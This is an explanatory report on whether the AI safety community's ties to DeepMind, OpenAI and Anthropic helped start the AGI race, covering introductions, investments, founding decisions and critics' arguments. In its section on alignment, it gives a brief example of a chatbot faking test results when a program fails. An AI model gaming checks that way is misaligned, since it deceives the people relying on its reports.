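# Did the AI safety community start the AGI race? Insiders' regrets and defences

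## Who the AI safety community is and what some members blame it for

The AI safety community is a network of researchers, funders, writers and campaigners who work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a disaster. Their main worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Three of the companies closest to building it, DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI and Anthropic, have had ties to the community since their earliest days. Members have argued for years about whether those ties make the community partly to blame for the companies' current race to build AGI.

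Oliver Habryka made the charge in January 2023, while explaining why Lightcone Infrastructure, which he runs, would close a Berkeley office that some 500 to 600 people had used. Lightcone is the organisation behind LessWrong, the community's main discussion site. In messages that Lightcone then published as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), he wrote that the community and its ideas had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of all three companies, and that he would feel better about a world without them. By contrast, Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that her best guess was that the good done by groups working on catastrophic risks had "substantially outweighed" the harm.

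Neither Bergal nor Habryka is neutral. Bergal's job is to fund the work she defends. Habryka had spent almost a decade building the community, and he admitted that some of his gloom might come from watching it turn professional and feeling less at home there.

### The people and the money

The oldest organisation in the network is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It became best known for warning people off AGI, but its official mission for the first several years was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field.

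From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started. His posts became the basis of LessWrong, and its readers, many of them as interested in how to reason well as in AI, became known as rationalists. In Oxford, academics studied the same worries at the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these worries to a much larger public. Most of the early money came from two technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Thiel seems to have stopped giving after 2015, while Tallinn was still giving 15 to 20 million dollars a year in 2021, much of it for AI safety.

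Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good, brought in far larger sums. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the biggest funder with ties to the movement, made AI safety a focus in 2016. In 2025, Bergal's team there gave away more than 150 million dollars just to draw people into the field, through courses, fellowships, conferences and student groups. The careers charity 80,000 Hours is a Coefficient Giving grantee. The rise of large language models explains some of the field's recent growth, but 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that the field would have grown much less without such recruitment.

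Bergal has some evidence that recruitment works. In 2023 her team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding, and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. She warns that these figures may be too high, because the funder ran the survey and found some respondents through the same programmes. Even so, the figures would have to be greatly inflated for recruitment to have had no effect.

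Some of those careers led into the AI companies. Neel Nanda read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel at 14, had a careers call with 80,000 Hours as a Cambridge student, took a job at Anthropic and now does safety research at Google DeepMind. Gabriel Wu went from running a student AI safety group at Harvard to alignment work at OpenAI. Bergal offers both as successes. Someone with Habryka's worries could turn the same evidence against her: a programme that reliably steers talented people towards AI will steer some of them into the companies. (The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, so it can't settle anything about how DeepMind or OpenAI began.)

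People still move between the AI safety community and AI companies. Paul Christiano, who had been active on LessWrong since 2010, worked on safety at OpenAI, left around 2021 to start the Alignment Research Center, and later joined the US government. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), a fellow safety researcher objected that ties to OpenAI had led people in the field, including the objector, to behave in "low-integrity ways".

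### Alignment, capabilities and the fear of a race

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Capabilities are what a system can do, and capabilities work makes systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. For example, teaching a chatbot to write programs is capabilities work, while finding out how to stop it from faking the test results when a program fails is alignment work.

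Plenty of research falls under both headings. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers makes it behave better and sell better. Habryka suspected that some researchers liked the ambiguity because the alignment label gave them credibility among effective altruists, and therefore access to a strong pool of recruits.

Slowing AI down had little support in the community for most of this period, and Habryka complained in October 2022 that hardly anyone would consider it. The community usually aimed for differential progress, which means speeding up alignment more than capabilities. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, calls this the community's plan in his essay series *What just happened?* (2026), though he thinks it guided effective altruists much more than it guided MIRI.

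An example with invented numbers shows how the plan was supposed to work. Suppose AGI is 15 years away and a reliable way to align it is 20 years away, leaving a dangerous gap of five years. A research project brings alignment three years closer but also brings AGI one year closer. AGI is now 14 years away and alignment is 17, so the gap has shrunk to three years. By the standard of differential progress, the project was worth doing even though it sped up AGI. If it had brought AGI four years closer, the gap would have grown to six years and the project would have done harm. Nobody can confidently measure how much a project speeds up alignment or AGI, which is a large part of why these arguments continue.

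The AGI race is the competition among companies, and later states, to build AGI first. Any of them that slows down loses ground to the others. People who wanted differential progress had two reasons to dread a race. It pulls money and talent into capabilities, so AGI comes sooner, and it makes waiting much harder. In the example, whoever reaches AGI in year 14 has to leave it unused for three years while alignment catches up. A company with no competitors might conceivably do that, but one with a rival six months behind almost certainly won't.

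Some members who shared this fear concluded instead that, if others were going to race regardless, it would be better to have careful people in the lead. This is the case for inside influence, which means joining, funding or advising an AI company in order to make it safer. It explains how people who dreaded a race could end up working for the companies in it without feeling that they had changed sides.

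### Who counts as an insider

In this report, an insider is someone who took part in the AI safety community's work or debates on preventing AI disaster, as a researcher, funder, writer or organiser. Some insiders also founded AI companies. Shane Legg, an early LessWrong participant, gave talks on the dangers of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. Dario Amodei was lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which helped turn the field towards practical experiments, and later co-founded Anthropic.

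Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of OpenAI's founders, are harder to place. Both spoke publicly about the dangers of AI, and *Timeline of AI safety* lists Musk among the field's main funders between 2013 and 2022, so there is a case for counting him as a member. But both were already powerful when they took up the subject, Musk at Tesla and SpaceX and Altman at the start-up investor Y Combinator, and they fit better as outsiders whom the warnings reached. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* (2026), a reply to Ngo, treats Musk in much this way, as someone who took up the topic without fully understanding the risk and went on to found a second AI company, xAI. Leaving the two men out is also practical, because people want to know whether the community's warnings moved powerful outsiders to start OpenAI, and counting them as members would settle that question by definition.

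### Four claims

The charge that the community started the race bundles together four claims, and the evidence for one does little for the others.

One is that the community **spread the idea of AGI**. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and so without hindsight about the boom that followed, Habryka wrote that talk of alignment had mainly made more people excited about AGI and keen to race towards it. A commenter on the opening essay of Ngo's *What just happened?* described how this could happen. Some people hear that AGI will matter enormously but don't believe it's dangerous. Others believe it is, and decide they had better win the race to have influence later. The commenter thought some of this was bound to happen once AGI got more attention, in which case it's not obvious that anyone made a mistake. Testing the claim requires knowing what the founders had read and when, and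 whether they could have got the idea elsewhere. They certainly could have, since the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) presented the prospect as very good news.

Another charge is that members **introduced founders to investors**. The evidence is testimony about who met whom. It is fairly easy to establish that an introduction took place, but very hard to judge how much it mattered, since an ambitious founder who misses one investor may well find another soon after.

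Another claim is that the community gave AI companies **money and legitimacy**. Grants and investments are recorded and can be compared with the other money a company was raising at the time, but legitimacy is harder to measure. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies from within the community, gives an example in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. He had complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic such as IT support and product management, while describing its listings as "handpicked" for tackling the world's most pressing problems. The charity took down one of the jobs he had flagged and left most of the others. A commenter defended safety work inside the companies, saying that worried employees can see what is going on, talk to capabilities researchers over lunch, and blow the whistle if necessary. Ellen answered that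 he cared about the whistle-blowing, and would believe in it when somebody did it. Neither had a measure of how many engineers or how much goodwill the companies gained from the listings.

The last claim is that the community's **researchers advanced the technology**. Habryka believed that people worried about AGI were responsible for "a very substantial fraction" of the progress towards it. He also considered another explanation, that the community attracts clever people who like strange ideas and would have been good at AI anyway, but thought it somewhat less likely. Papers and products can show who did the work, but whether it mattered depends on how close other teams were to the same results.

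### Took part, sooner, worse

People also make each of these claims at different strengths, often without saying which they mean. The weakest is that members took part in the race, a stronger one is that they made it happen sooner, and the strongest is that they made the outcome worse.

Habryka addressed all three in his January message. He was fairly confident that the community had a substantial role in founding the companies. He also thought it had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that AGI would arrive earlier because of it. He was "quite uncertain" whether the world would be better off without the companies.

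Documents and witnesses can show that members took part. Showing that they made anything happen sooner requires an estimate of what would have happened without them, which no document records. Showing that they made things worse also requires a view on what good the lost years would have done. Habryka thought humanity's chances of survival rise "a good amount with more time", but someone who expects the extra years to be wasted can agree with him about the acceleration without thinking it did much harm. A defender can also argue that anyone who blames the community for the companies has to credit it with the warnings too, and that a world without the community might have met AGI slightly later but much less prepared. Another commenter on Ngo's opening essay made a narrower case of this kind for Anthropic, granting that it had sped up capabilities but arguing that it had done more alignment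 work than whichever company would otherwise have held its place.

Conversely, an extra competitor might not change when AGI arrives but still make every company less willing to pause. Habryka feared that Anthropic, if its leaders proved untrustworthy, would just be "adding another player to an AI arms race". That complaint would stand even if Anthropic had not brought AGI forward at all.

Much of the dispute consists of people answering a charge their opponents haven't made. For example, a critic documents a meeting and treats it as proof of harm. A defender argues that language models were coming anyway, which answers the charge that the community made them arrive sooner, but treats this as if it also cleared everyone of taking part.

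Most of the argument concerns five episodes:

- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London. The dispute is about introductions and early investment.
- **2015:** OpenAI launches with the backing of Musk and Altman. The dispute is about whether warnings about AI prompted them to start it.
- **2017:** Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI 30 million dollars. The dispute is about what the money bought, and whether it lent the company a good name.
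- **2017 to 2022:** Safety researchers inside the companies work on training with human feedback and on larger language models. The dispute is about how much this advanced capabilities.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI staff, Dario Amodei among them, found Anthropic. The dispute is about whether a company that puts safety first slows the race or adds to it.

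## DeepMind: the introduction to Peter Thiel and the early investments

DeepMind is the London laboratory behind AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded it to build AGI, and Google bought it in 2014. Two people from the AI safety community helped it before the sale. Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor, when DeepMind had almost nothing. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, bought a small stake later, when the company already had backers.

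### How the founders reached Thiel

Legg believed in AGI before he had much to do with the community. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his views around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Around then he worked for Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had met Yudkowsky when Yudkowsky was a teenager. Legg suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, who was looking for a book title.

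Legg also took the danger seriously. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's institute. In 2011 he told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, followed closely by an engineered pathogen. The journalist Keach Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, an extract from her book *The Optimist*, counts a DeepMind co-founder among the people Yudkowsky inspired. She almost certainly means Legg. But if Kurzweil had already persuaded Legg that AGI was coming, Yudkowsky probably contributed more to his worry about AGI than to his ambition to build it.

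Legg met Hassabis in London. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that they met at a safety lecture. The more familiar account is that they met at University College London's Gatsby unit, where both were researchers. The two accounts don't conflict if the lecture was at the unit or nearby.

In August 2010 Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel, then one of the institute's main donors, had helped to start the summit. *Book Review*, on the newsletter Millicosm, reports Mallaby's account that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel. *DoomsdAI*, a 2025 New York Times profile of Yudkowsky reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next, also states without qualification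 that he made the introduction, as does Hagey. Sam Altman went further in a February 2023 tweet, crediting Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion.

Hassabis gives himself the main role in the introduction to Thiel. In interviews he has said that he spent about a year planning how to meet Thiel, and that he went to the summit because he knew Thiel would give a party for the speakers. He expected to get only a minute with Thiel, so instead of pitching he talked about chess, which both men played well, and about why the balance between the bishop and the knight makes it such a good game. Thiel invited him back the next day to present the company, and Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, then invested.

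Both versions can be true, since Yudkowsky could have introduced Hassabis to Thiel and then left them to talk about chess. But they suggest different things about what would have happened without the introduction. If Hassabis had already picked out Thiel and got himself invited to the house, he would probably have spoken to him without Yudkowsky's help. Reaching him without the summit would have been much harder. The community had built a conference where two unknown researchers could describe a plan for AGI to an audience that included a billionaire, and in 2010 there were very few other places to do that.

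Hagey argues that Yudkowsky deeply influenced Thiel's early AI investments. If she is right, the community did more for DeepMind's first round than make one introduction, because it had also helped to make Thiel receptive. It is hard to say how receptive he would have been anyway, since he liked unfashionable technology and could have read Kurzweil as easily as Legg did.

### Could DeepMind have found another backer?

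Hassabis remembers 2010 as a bad time to ask for money. At Stanford in 2026, he recalled pitching a few venture capitalists on a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. "People were quite confused," he said (McDowell, 2026). This gives some support to Altman's view that funding was scarce. But founders of ordinary companies also get many refusals, and the confusion of a few investors doesn't show that everyone else would have said no.

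Thiel's behaviour, which Mallaby describes in *The Infinity Machine*, is better evidence. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of the book, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few others believed in the idea. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre thing to think about AGI in 2012, but it looks less odd given other events around that time. That autumn a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought Hinton's small company the following March, and by the end of 2013 Facebook had hired Yann LeCun to run an AI laboratory.

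Other investors had also arrived by then. Horizons Ventures, which manages money for the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, had no particular connection with the AI safety community and invested in DeepMind anyway. Elon Musk put money in as well. Tallinn was also backing Vicarious, another company with ambitions to build general intelligence, at around the same time, so DeepMind was not even the only start-up of its kind to find funds. (Vicarious is weaker evidence than Horizons, since Tallinn himself belonged to the community.)

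The introduction therefore mattered most for about two years. If Thiel had turned Hassabis down in 2010, Hassabis might well have found another investor within a year, because he had already founded and run a video-game studio and knew how to raise money. At worst he would have had to wait until deep learning became fashionable. But a DeepMind that started in late 2012 would have had to compete with Google and Facebook for researchers. DeepMind's first famous result, a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, came out in December 2013, and a company that started late would not have had it to show to buyers. Hassabis might instead have led a team inside one of the big companies from the beginning.

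The effect can't be measured, but a reasonable guess is that the community brought DeepMind forward by between a few months and two years, and made it more likely to exist as a separate company at all. Bringing DeepMind forward by two years would have brought AGI forward by much less, because Hinton's group got its image-recognition result without DeepMind's help, and the large technology companies would have invested heavily in neural networks after that anyway. Someone who thinks the race began with DeepMind, because rivals later organised themselves against it, will give the introduction to Thiel more weight than someone who thinks the race began with the image-recognition result.

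### Jaan Tallinn's 1%

Tallinn became interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's blog posts, which were so numerous that he wrote software to order them and make them easier to read. In March 2009 the two men met for four hours at a restaurant at San Francisco airport, where Tallinn looked for flaws in the argument that AI could end humanity and found none. He gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, then began investing in the companies that worried him.

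People often name Tallinn and Thiel together as DeepMind's funders, which Tallinn has called "moderately misleading". He says he took no part in the first round. His investment fund joined the next two, the series B and series C, and ended up with about 1% of the company. His account of meeting Hassabis is consistent with this. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had to walk up to Hassabis at a conference to get to know him. Elsewhere he has said they first became acquainted around 2011, after Thiel had already invested.

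The stake was also small in dollar terms. Press reports of what Google paid for DeepMind in 2014 ranged from about $400 million to $650 million, which would make 1% worth between $4 million and $6.5 million. Yet Tallinn also joined DeepMind's board, and a 1% stake would not normally come with a board seat.

He has given two reasons for investing. The first was to have a voice. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he always had a dilemma about "not wanting to directly accelerate" the companies, so he avoided becoming a majority investor and tried to own just enough for people to listen to him. The second was to offer founders an investor who could turn down a profit if he thought that would do good. Venture capitalists have to answer for other people's money, whereas he was investing his own. If the founders felt uneasy about a defence contract, he would not push them to sign it.

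His other reason was to "displace money that doesn't care", as he put it in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). The idea is that a company raising money will get it from somebody, and it's better for that investor to worry about AI than only about returns.

Whether displacement works depends on how easily the company could have filled the round without Tallinn. Suppose a start-up wants 10 million dollars and careless investors are offering 12 million. If Tallinn supplies 1 million of the 10, he takes a careless investor's place without speeding up the company's growth. But if the careless investors are offering only 8 million, he displaces nobody and the company gets 9 million instead of 8, which is the acceleration he wanted to avoid.

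By that test, displacement is a poor defence of the first round. The harder it was for DeepMind to raise money in 2010, the more likely it is that it wouldn't otherwise have raised the amount Thiel invested, and everyone who praises Yudkowsky's introduction as decisive implies that raising money was hard. The later rounds are less clear. DeepMind had attracted other investors by then, but Mallaby also describes money becoming uncomfortably tight before the sale to Google, so DeepMind may not have been able to replace all of Tallinn's money either. Tallinn owned only about 1% of the company, so his investment can't have displaced much other money or sped up DeepMind's work much.

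The argument that Tallinn's investment gave him a voice at DeepMind is a better one, since a board member can raise objections whether he owns 1% of the company or 20%. But Semafor's profile gives no example of a decision that changed because he was on the board, and his friends and critics are arguing over an effect that nobody has described. He may still have had influence that outsiders can't see, as board members seldom talk about such things.

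### The sale to Google and the safety terms

Hassabis disliked fundraising, and he had to do more of it after Thiel stopped investing. Facebook offered more than Google to buy DeepMind, but after talking with Mark Zuckerberg, Hassabis was not convinced that Zuckerberg thought AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also made a bid. He may have helped alert Google to DeepMind earlier by boasting about his investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder.

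The LessWrong *Book review* interprets Mallaby's account to mean that Google won mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. At the time, it seemed doubtful that Musk could raise the money for that without Thiel's backing. OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that an independent laboratory can raise enough, with difficulty. The reviewer adds that accounts conflict over whether Google or Musk offered DeepMind more autonomy, so it would be wrong to present the sale as a simple choice of money over independence.

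Because Tallinn had deliberately kept his share in DeepMind small, so as not to speed the company up, he couldn't offer it a way to stay independent when it ran short of money. Perhaps he could not have afforded to in any case. Still, neither of the community's two rich men with a connection to DeepMind was an alternative to Google, since one thought the company had become too expensive and Tallinn had only ever wanted a say in it.

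As conditions of the sale, the founders got Google to agree to set up an ethics and safety board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Of DeepMind's leaders, Suleyman wanted the board most, and he kept pressing Google for it. According to Hal Hodson's 2019 reporting in The Economist's magazine *1843*, the founders also secured an agreement giving the board control over any AGI that DeepMind built. On paper this was a remarkable concession, because Google was paying hundreds of millions of dollars for a company whose purpose was to build AGI.

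In practice DeepMind's founders lost most of the control they had sought under Google. The safety board met in 2015 at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, where Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. By the end of the year both were backing OpenAI, which Hassabis saw as a double-cross. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and made the combined group responsible for the models in its products. In February 2025 Google dropped a public promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, in a blog post that Hassabis co-signed.

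The conditions may have restrained Google for some years, but the founders' bargaining position was strongest before they sold. Afterwards they could do little more than argue or threaten to resign. Investors had even less influence, since Google had bought their shares. Tallinn's assurance that he would never push a founder into a defence contract could not bind the next owner.

Yudkowsky seems to have seen this weakness. A former MIRI researcher recalled that he and a colleague told her DeepMind would not stop dangerous research even if it had good reasons to. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't remember this and that it didn't sound like him. He suggested he might have said it wasn't clear that Hassabis had the power to stop Google's chief executive from "turning up the dial on an AGI". That worry is plausible, since Mallaby describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and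 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

### What Yudkowsky and Tallinn think now

Yudkowsky does not appear to have expressed any public regret about the introduction. The profile that DT Next reprinted credits him with bringing DeepMind and Thiel together, but does not quote him on it. In the same profile, he calls the people running the AI companies "crazed mad scientists driving headlong toward disaster" and wants the law to shut all the companies down. He has written fairly kindly of Hassabis, describing him as "more clueful than many" though "not on quite the same page".

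His silence is weak evidence of how he feels about the introduction. He may think it made little difference, or that it was sensible given what he knew in 2010, when a founder who took the danger seriously must have looked better than one who didn't. Critics who speak of insiders' regrets should not claim that he regrets the introduction.

Tallinn has been much more open. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor in April 2023. A month earlier the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and the laboratories he had funded did not sign. He complained of a "dissonance" between leaders' private worry and their reluctance to act on it publicly. At the end of May, Hassabis and Legg did sign a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But Tallinn had been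 asking for action, and the statement did not commit them to any.

He complained about the whole strategy, which by then covered more than 100 start-ups, including Anthropic, and over 100 million dollars. He had wanted investors who cared about safety to make the companies more careful. By 2023 he thought that even the careful companies could no longer control the technology, because all of them were moving too fast, and he wanted governments to limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a model.

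He was no more hopeful about investors' influence when he spoke to the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold in April 2026. He said he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. He now puts his effort into creating public demand for regulation. Asked about safety research that ends up improving capabilities, he answered that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that people can be fairly sure of affecting AI without knowing whether the effect will be good or bad. The remark could also describe his stake in DeepMind, although he wasn't discussing it at the time.

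Tallinn says he respects Hassabis a lot and still counts him as a friend. He told Manifold that he was encouraged when Hassabis called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026. He also said Hassabis had once planned to build up a comfortable lead over everyone else, stop at some point, and use the lead to make AI safe. That plan is probably the best case for having helped DeepMind. In Tallinn's account, it failed when OpenAI came along, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because talent and ideas move so freely that nobody stays far ahead. The plan also required powerful people to leave DeepMind alone while it pulled away, but Facebook, Google and Musk were already bidding for the company less than four years after it began.

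## OpenAI's founding: whether warnings about AI produced a rival laboratory

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs, a billion dollars in pledges and a promise to share its work with everyone. The founders presented it as a safeguard against one company, most likely Google, controlling a machine far smarter than people. Many members of the AI safety community thought OpenAI would make AI more dangerous, because Google's DeepMind now had a rival. Yet Musk and Altman had both read the community's warnings, and both cited the danger of AI as a reason for starting the lab.

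### How the warnings reached Musk and Altman

According to Ben Hoffman's LessWrong essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), Musk found the arguments of people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom persuasive but at first thought a colony on Mars might save humanity. Hassabis, who headed the company Musk later set out to rival, talked him out of this idea and helped make him afraid of AI. Hoffman quotes a press profile of Musk in which Hassabis, on a visit to SpaceX, told him that AI would simply follow humans to Mars.

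In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The following January he attended a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers, including Hassabis, met people who worried about AI. Within two weeks Musk had promised the institute $10 million for safety research. Up to this point, he was doing roughly what the community hoped a wealthy person persuaded by its warnings would do.

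Altman had read Bostrom too. In a blog post in February 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended *Superintelligence*. In a sequel, he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI.

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is the earliest in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection on LessWrong. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* prints a longer version, which includes Altman's proposal for a "Manhattan Project for AI"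 at Y Combinator. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn start-up-style pay.

Altman's reasoning was close to the AI safety community's. In 2015 most of its members would have agreed that nobody could stop AI. He differed from them only in concluding that he and Musk should therefore build it themselves.

That summer Altman held a dinner in Menlo Park, California, to discuss starting an AI research organisation. Musk came, as did Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who both became co-founders of OpenAI. Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, three researchers who cared about safety, also came, and all three later worked at OpenAI. The guest list is good evidence that people close to the community heard the plan months before the launch, but it doesn't show what they advised. Their later jobs suggest they didn't think OpenAI was hopeless, though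 someone who wished it had never started might still have joined to make it safer.

### What the trial added

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and Altman for abandoning the nonprofit mission, and the case reached a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes his testimony about an argument with Larry Page of Google. Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said that would be fine so long as the AI survived, and when Musk objected, Page called him a "speciesist". Musk told the jury that this insult was the reason OpenAI exists, and that he had decided the opposite of Google would be "an open-source non-profit". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his testimony that Google at the time had all the money, computers and talent.

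Musk had a reason to tell this story, because his case depended on persuading the jury that he had founded a charity to protect humanity. According to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, he also claimed to have come up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people and supplied all the initial money. In OpenAI's published account, he left because he couldn't get majority equity and full control. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and it never ruled on the merits of the case.

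The emails disclosed through the lawsuit are better evidence than the testimony because their writers weren't addressing a jury. They confirm that Musk feared DeepMind. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Brockman and Sutskever later wrote that Musk was concerned Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship".

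Musk worried about who would control AGI, whereas Yudkowsky had spent fifteen years warning that nobody would, and that a badly aligned machine would kill everyone whichever company built it. Building a second laboratory makes some sense if you fear a dictatorship, but if nobody can yet control the machine, it mostly adds another way for disaster to happen. Musk talked about both dangers, but only his fear of Google and Hassabis explains why he would want a rival to DeepMind.

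The documents show that Musk and Altman had read Bostrom's book, that Musk attended the conference, and that both wanted someone to beat Google. It is reasonable to infer that Musk would not have backed a laboratory without the book and the conference, but he had other sources of alarm, including Page's indifference and Hassabis's remark about Mars. The inference is even weaker for Altman. One LessWrong commenter wrote that Musk was scared of what Hassabis might do with AGI, while Altman already wanted to do "cool stuff with AI" whatever the risk.

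### Alexander's case against openness

Scott Alexander, whose Slate Star Codex was among the most widely read rationalist blogs, objected within a week of OpenAI's launch. His essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) is mostly about the lab's promise to give its research away.

He asked readers to imagine two developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy the human race, and will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral would win any fair race. The hope had therefore always been that the cleverest researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the AI on while Dr. Good is still testing.

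Alexander doubted that AI would improve slowly and stay easy to control. If it did, he conceded, openness would be sensible, because wide access would stop anyone from using the only advanced AI to dominate everybody else. But evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, and those hominids needed only tens of thousands more to build nuclear weapons. By analogy, a machine as clever as a cow might be a short step from one cleverer than any person, leaving no time for ordinary people to get useful AIs of their own. Computers also do what programmers tell them to do, which is often not what the programmers meant, so developers would need to do a lot of careful testing while their machines were still at the cow stage. Publishing the designs would lose them that chance.

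Altman had already answered in an interview about the launch that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that a great many AIs would likewise keep the occasional dangerous one in check. Alexander thought this assumed that anyone would be able to "use" such a machine at all, which was the point in doubt. He was also much less afraid of monopoly than the founders were. He pointed out that people had once been terrified of Microsoft, and then Apple and Google overtook it. If a company became dangerously powerful, the government would probably break it up. He thought that even Google taking over the world would be a smaller disaster than extinction.

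That part of the essay is the least convincing, since a government can break up a company only if it notices the danger in time. Others in the community took concentrated power more seriously. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described disagreement about openness both within the community and outside it, and thought many people were "justifiably afraid" of a few people controlling AGI. Viktoriya Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which held a conference Musk attended and republished Alexander's essay on its website.

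Musk must have known about the criticism, because Hassabis sent him a link to Alexander's essay at the start of January 2016 and asked for his counter-arguments, in an exchange that Internal Tech Emails has published. Musk passed on Sutskever's assessment of the essay. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. The "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he explained, and "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being.

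OpenAI became much less open, and Musk complained about this in court ten years later. So far, AI has improved through years of visible steps instead of one sudden leap. Both facts weaken Alexander's argument about publishing designs. But secrecy doesn't help with his other worry, that competition pushes developers to skip tests.

He was puzzled that people who had read Bostrom could have done this. He thought they might know something he didn't, or might have made a simple mistake. His gloomiest explanation was that OpenAI was "an act of desperation". People in the field had given him the impression that several careless teams were already speeding up, and that a careful developer could no longer match them without taking a big risk. If that was right, the race had begun before OpenAI opened, and the founders' earliest prominent critic had given them a fairly good defence.

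### Hoffman and Yudkowsky on a second leader

Hoffman's 2017 essay had less to do with openness. He argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence.

If the research did lead there, Hoffman concluded, a rival made DeepMind more dangerous than it had been on its own. DeepMind had been well ahead of everyone else, so it had time to stop and check its work. Once OpenAI was a credible competitor, DeepMind could no longer be sure of having that time. Two well-meaning teams can push each other to rush, because each trusts itself more than the other. If one seems to be skipping precautions, the other may release an AI that is only probably safe in order to get in first. Publishing the results would then help further competitors, who might not care about safety at all.

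Hoffman thought it more likely that the research had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would draw money, attention and talent away from places such as MIRI that were working on the long-term problem. Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant ever to OpenAI. A newcomer who had heard about AI safety and wanted to help would look for the field's most visible organisation and find a laboratory doing ordinary AI research instead.

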